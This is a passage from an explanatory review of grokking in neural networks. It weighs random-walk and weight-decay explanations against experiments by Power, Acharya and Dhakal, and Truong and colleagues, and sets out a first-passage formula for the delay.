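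These results can all be true because they use different measures, and a network can become sharper by one measure while staying the same by another. In the model uv, the floor is about 50 times as sharp at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1). Relative flatness for the weight u alone is u² times the curvature in that direction, v², so it equals 1 at both points.

A random walk with equal noise on every weight spends most of its time in the regions with the most volume. Fan and colleagues measured something close to volume, and their networks generalised as they moved into narrower regions. An entropic pull towards wide regions would have opposed this movement. The theory could still hold, because many small solutions can together occupy more volume than a few large ones, and a measurement around a single solution cannot detect this.

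### Adding noise on purpose

If random movement along the floor produces grokking, more of it should shorten the delay. Power and colleagues tried several kinds of noise when training on the table of reorderings, with a limit of 100,000 steps. In one variant, they computed exact gradients and added a random number with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every weight at each step. If nothing counteracted this noise, it would move each weight by about 0.3 over the whole run. They also tried mini-batches, dropout and random changes to the weights before each gradient calculation.

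Noise helped the networks to generalise, but weight decay helped far more. Decay towards the initial weights worked well, though not quite as well as decay towards zero, so small weights cannot be the whole reason that weight decay helps. The random-walk theory can explain this result, because each kind of decay confines the search to a smaller part of the floor. A theory of steady movement can also explain it, because each kind pulls the weights along the floor in a fixed direction.

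Acharya and Dhakal ran the test that comes closest to Kozyrev's model. They replaced AdamW with plain gradient steps plus equal Gaussian noise on every weight, tried noise levels from 0.001 to 0.1, and trained for up to a million steps. No run generalised fully, but with a noise level of 0.01, accuracy reached about 60–80%, which was better than without noise.

Two features of the experiment weaken this result as evidence against the walk. It changed the optimiser along with the noise, so plain gradient steps may have caused the failure. It also used the moduli 23 and 67, but AdamW showed long delays only at moduli between 29 and 59. At 23, even AdamW made little progress, and at 67 and above it generalised without a delay. The accuracy of 60–80% is also far above chance, which is below 5% for both moduli, so equal noise evidently moved the networks towards the rule.

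Acharya and Dhakal attribute the failure to geometry. They describe the set of solutions as low-dimensional, so that random noise is almost perpendicular to it, and argue that Adam redirects the noise along the set. But in an overparameterised network, the set of zero-loss solutions can have more dimensions than there are directions across it. Equal noise on every weight would then act mostly along the set, and the problem would be that the noise has no preferred direction.

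Methods that speed up grokking do not settle the question either. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob equalise the speed in different directions, which could speed up any kind of movement along a floor. The method of Lee and colleagues strengthens steady pushes sixfold, but in the long run it also multiplies the effect of each random push by six. A random walk would then cover the same distance in up to 36 times fewer steps, before accounting for Adam's rescaling.

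### Removing weight decay after the fit

A more direct test is to remove one possible cause at the moment the network has fitted its data. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, did this with small networks trained with AdamW. They left three runs alone, and all three generalised. At the moment of the fit, they froze the norm of the weights in three other runs and switched off weight decay in three more, and none of these six generalised.

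They also measured the angle between the current weights and the weights at the moment of the fit. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor hardly changes which answer the network prefers, so the weights also have to turn. The successful runs generalised at about 47°, while the six unsuccessful runs ended at 10° to 13°. Any noise from the optimiser was still present in the runs without weight decay, but it did not turn the weights far enough.

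Six failures do not show that generalisation was impossible. In the later study *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong and colleagues conclude that a high norm delays grokking but does not prevent it, and that runs which seem to show prevention were stopped too early. They found that each extra 10% of norm roughly doubled the wait. In the first-passage study, the norm was about 109 when the networks fitted the training data and about 50 when they normally generalised, a much wider range than Truong and colleagues tested. If the doubling held over that whole range, freezing the norm at 109 would lengthen the wait about 300 times.

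The first-passage study also gives a formula for the delay. It treats grokking as the moment when the squared norm V, which weight decay shrinks exponentially, first reaches a threshold V*:

delay ≈ ln(V at the fit / V*) / (2κηλ).

The factor κ corrects for the norm shrinking more slowly under AdamW than it would under weight decay alone. The researchers estimated κ and V* from a single setting: η = 0.001, λ = 1 and addition modulo 97. There κ is about 0.25, V* is about 2,500 and V at the fit is about 11,900, so the formula gives a delay of about 3,100 steps.

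With these two constants fixed, the formula predicted the delays of 26 runs with other learning rates and weight decays. Its average error was 17.7%, although the longest delay was 41 times the shortest. To use the formula, the researchers still had to measure the norm at the fit in each run. The error rose to 23.3% when they added runs with another type of network and other moduli, and it was 67% at modulus 53.

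At the fit, weight decay alone would remove about 24 from V at each step. V actually falls by a quarter of that, so the gradient steps must add back about 18. Adam moves each of the network's roughly 220,000 weights by about 0.001 per step, which would add only about 0.22 to V if the directions were random. By this rough estimate, the gradient steps push the weights outwards consistently, as Prieto and colleagues found when they compared the directions of updates and weights.

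The variation between runs is also evidence against a chance search. When an event has the same small probability of happening at each step, as in radioactive decay, the waiting times vary by about as much as their average. Kozyrev's formula for leaving a region describes a process of this kind. In the first-passage study, the waiting times of runs with the same settings differed by only about 20%.

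Each intervention was tested in three runs, all in the same setting. The two other studies of the weight norm, including *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, come from the same laboratory, so they are not independent replications. Repeating the work would take little compute, since the 293 runs in that earlier study take about two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

Other groups have confirmed parts of this explanation. Boursier and colleagues' two-phase theorem gives the same time scale, 1/(ηλ), for movement along the floor. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) solves a linear model in which the test loss falls on a time scale of one over the weight decay. Nanda and colleagues found that transformers took much longer to generalise with less weight decay. None of these studies repeated the test of removing weight decay after the model had fit the training data.

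The formula also has a limited range. Truong and colleagues tested it only with AdamW. With the same settings, plain SGD reached only 1.9% training accuracy in 20,000 steps. Without weight decay, the formula gives an infinite delay, yet the million-step run of Power and colleagues used no weight decay and still generalised.

That run used small random batches, so noise may have contributed to it. It also used a classification loss, which keeps pulling the weights along a sloping floor, and Adam, which can become unstable late in training. The closest comparison with exact gradients is on the table of reorderings. There, Power and colleagues saw some generalisation without batch noise or weight decay, but only when the training set held a large share of the table.
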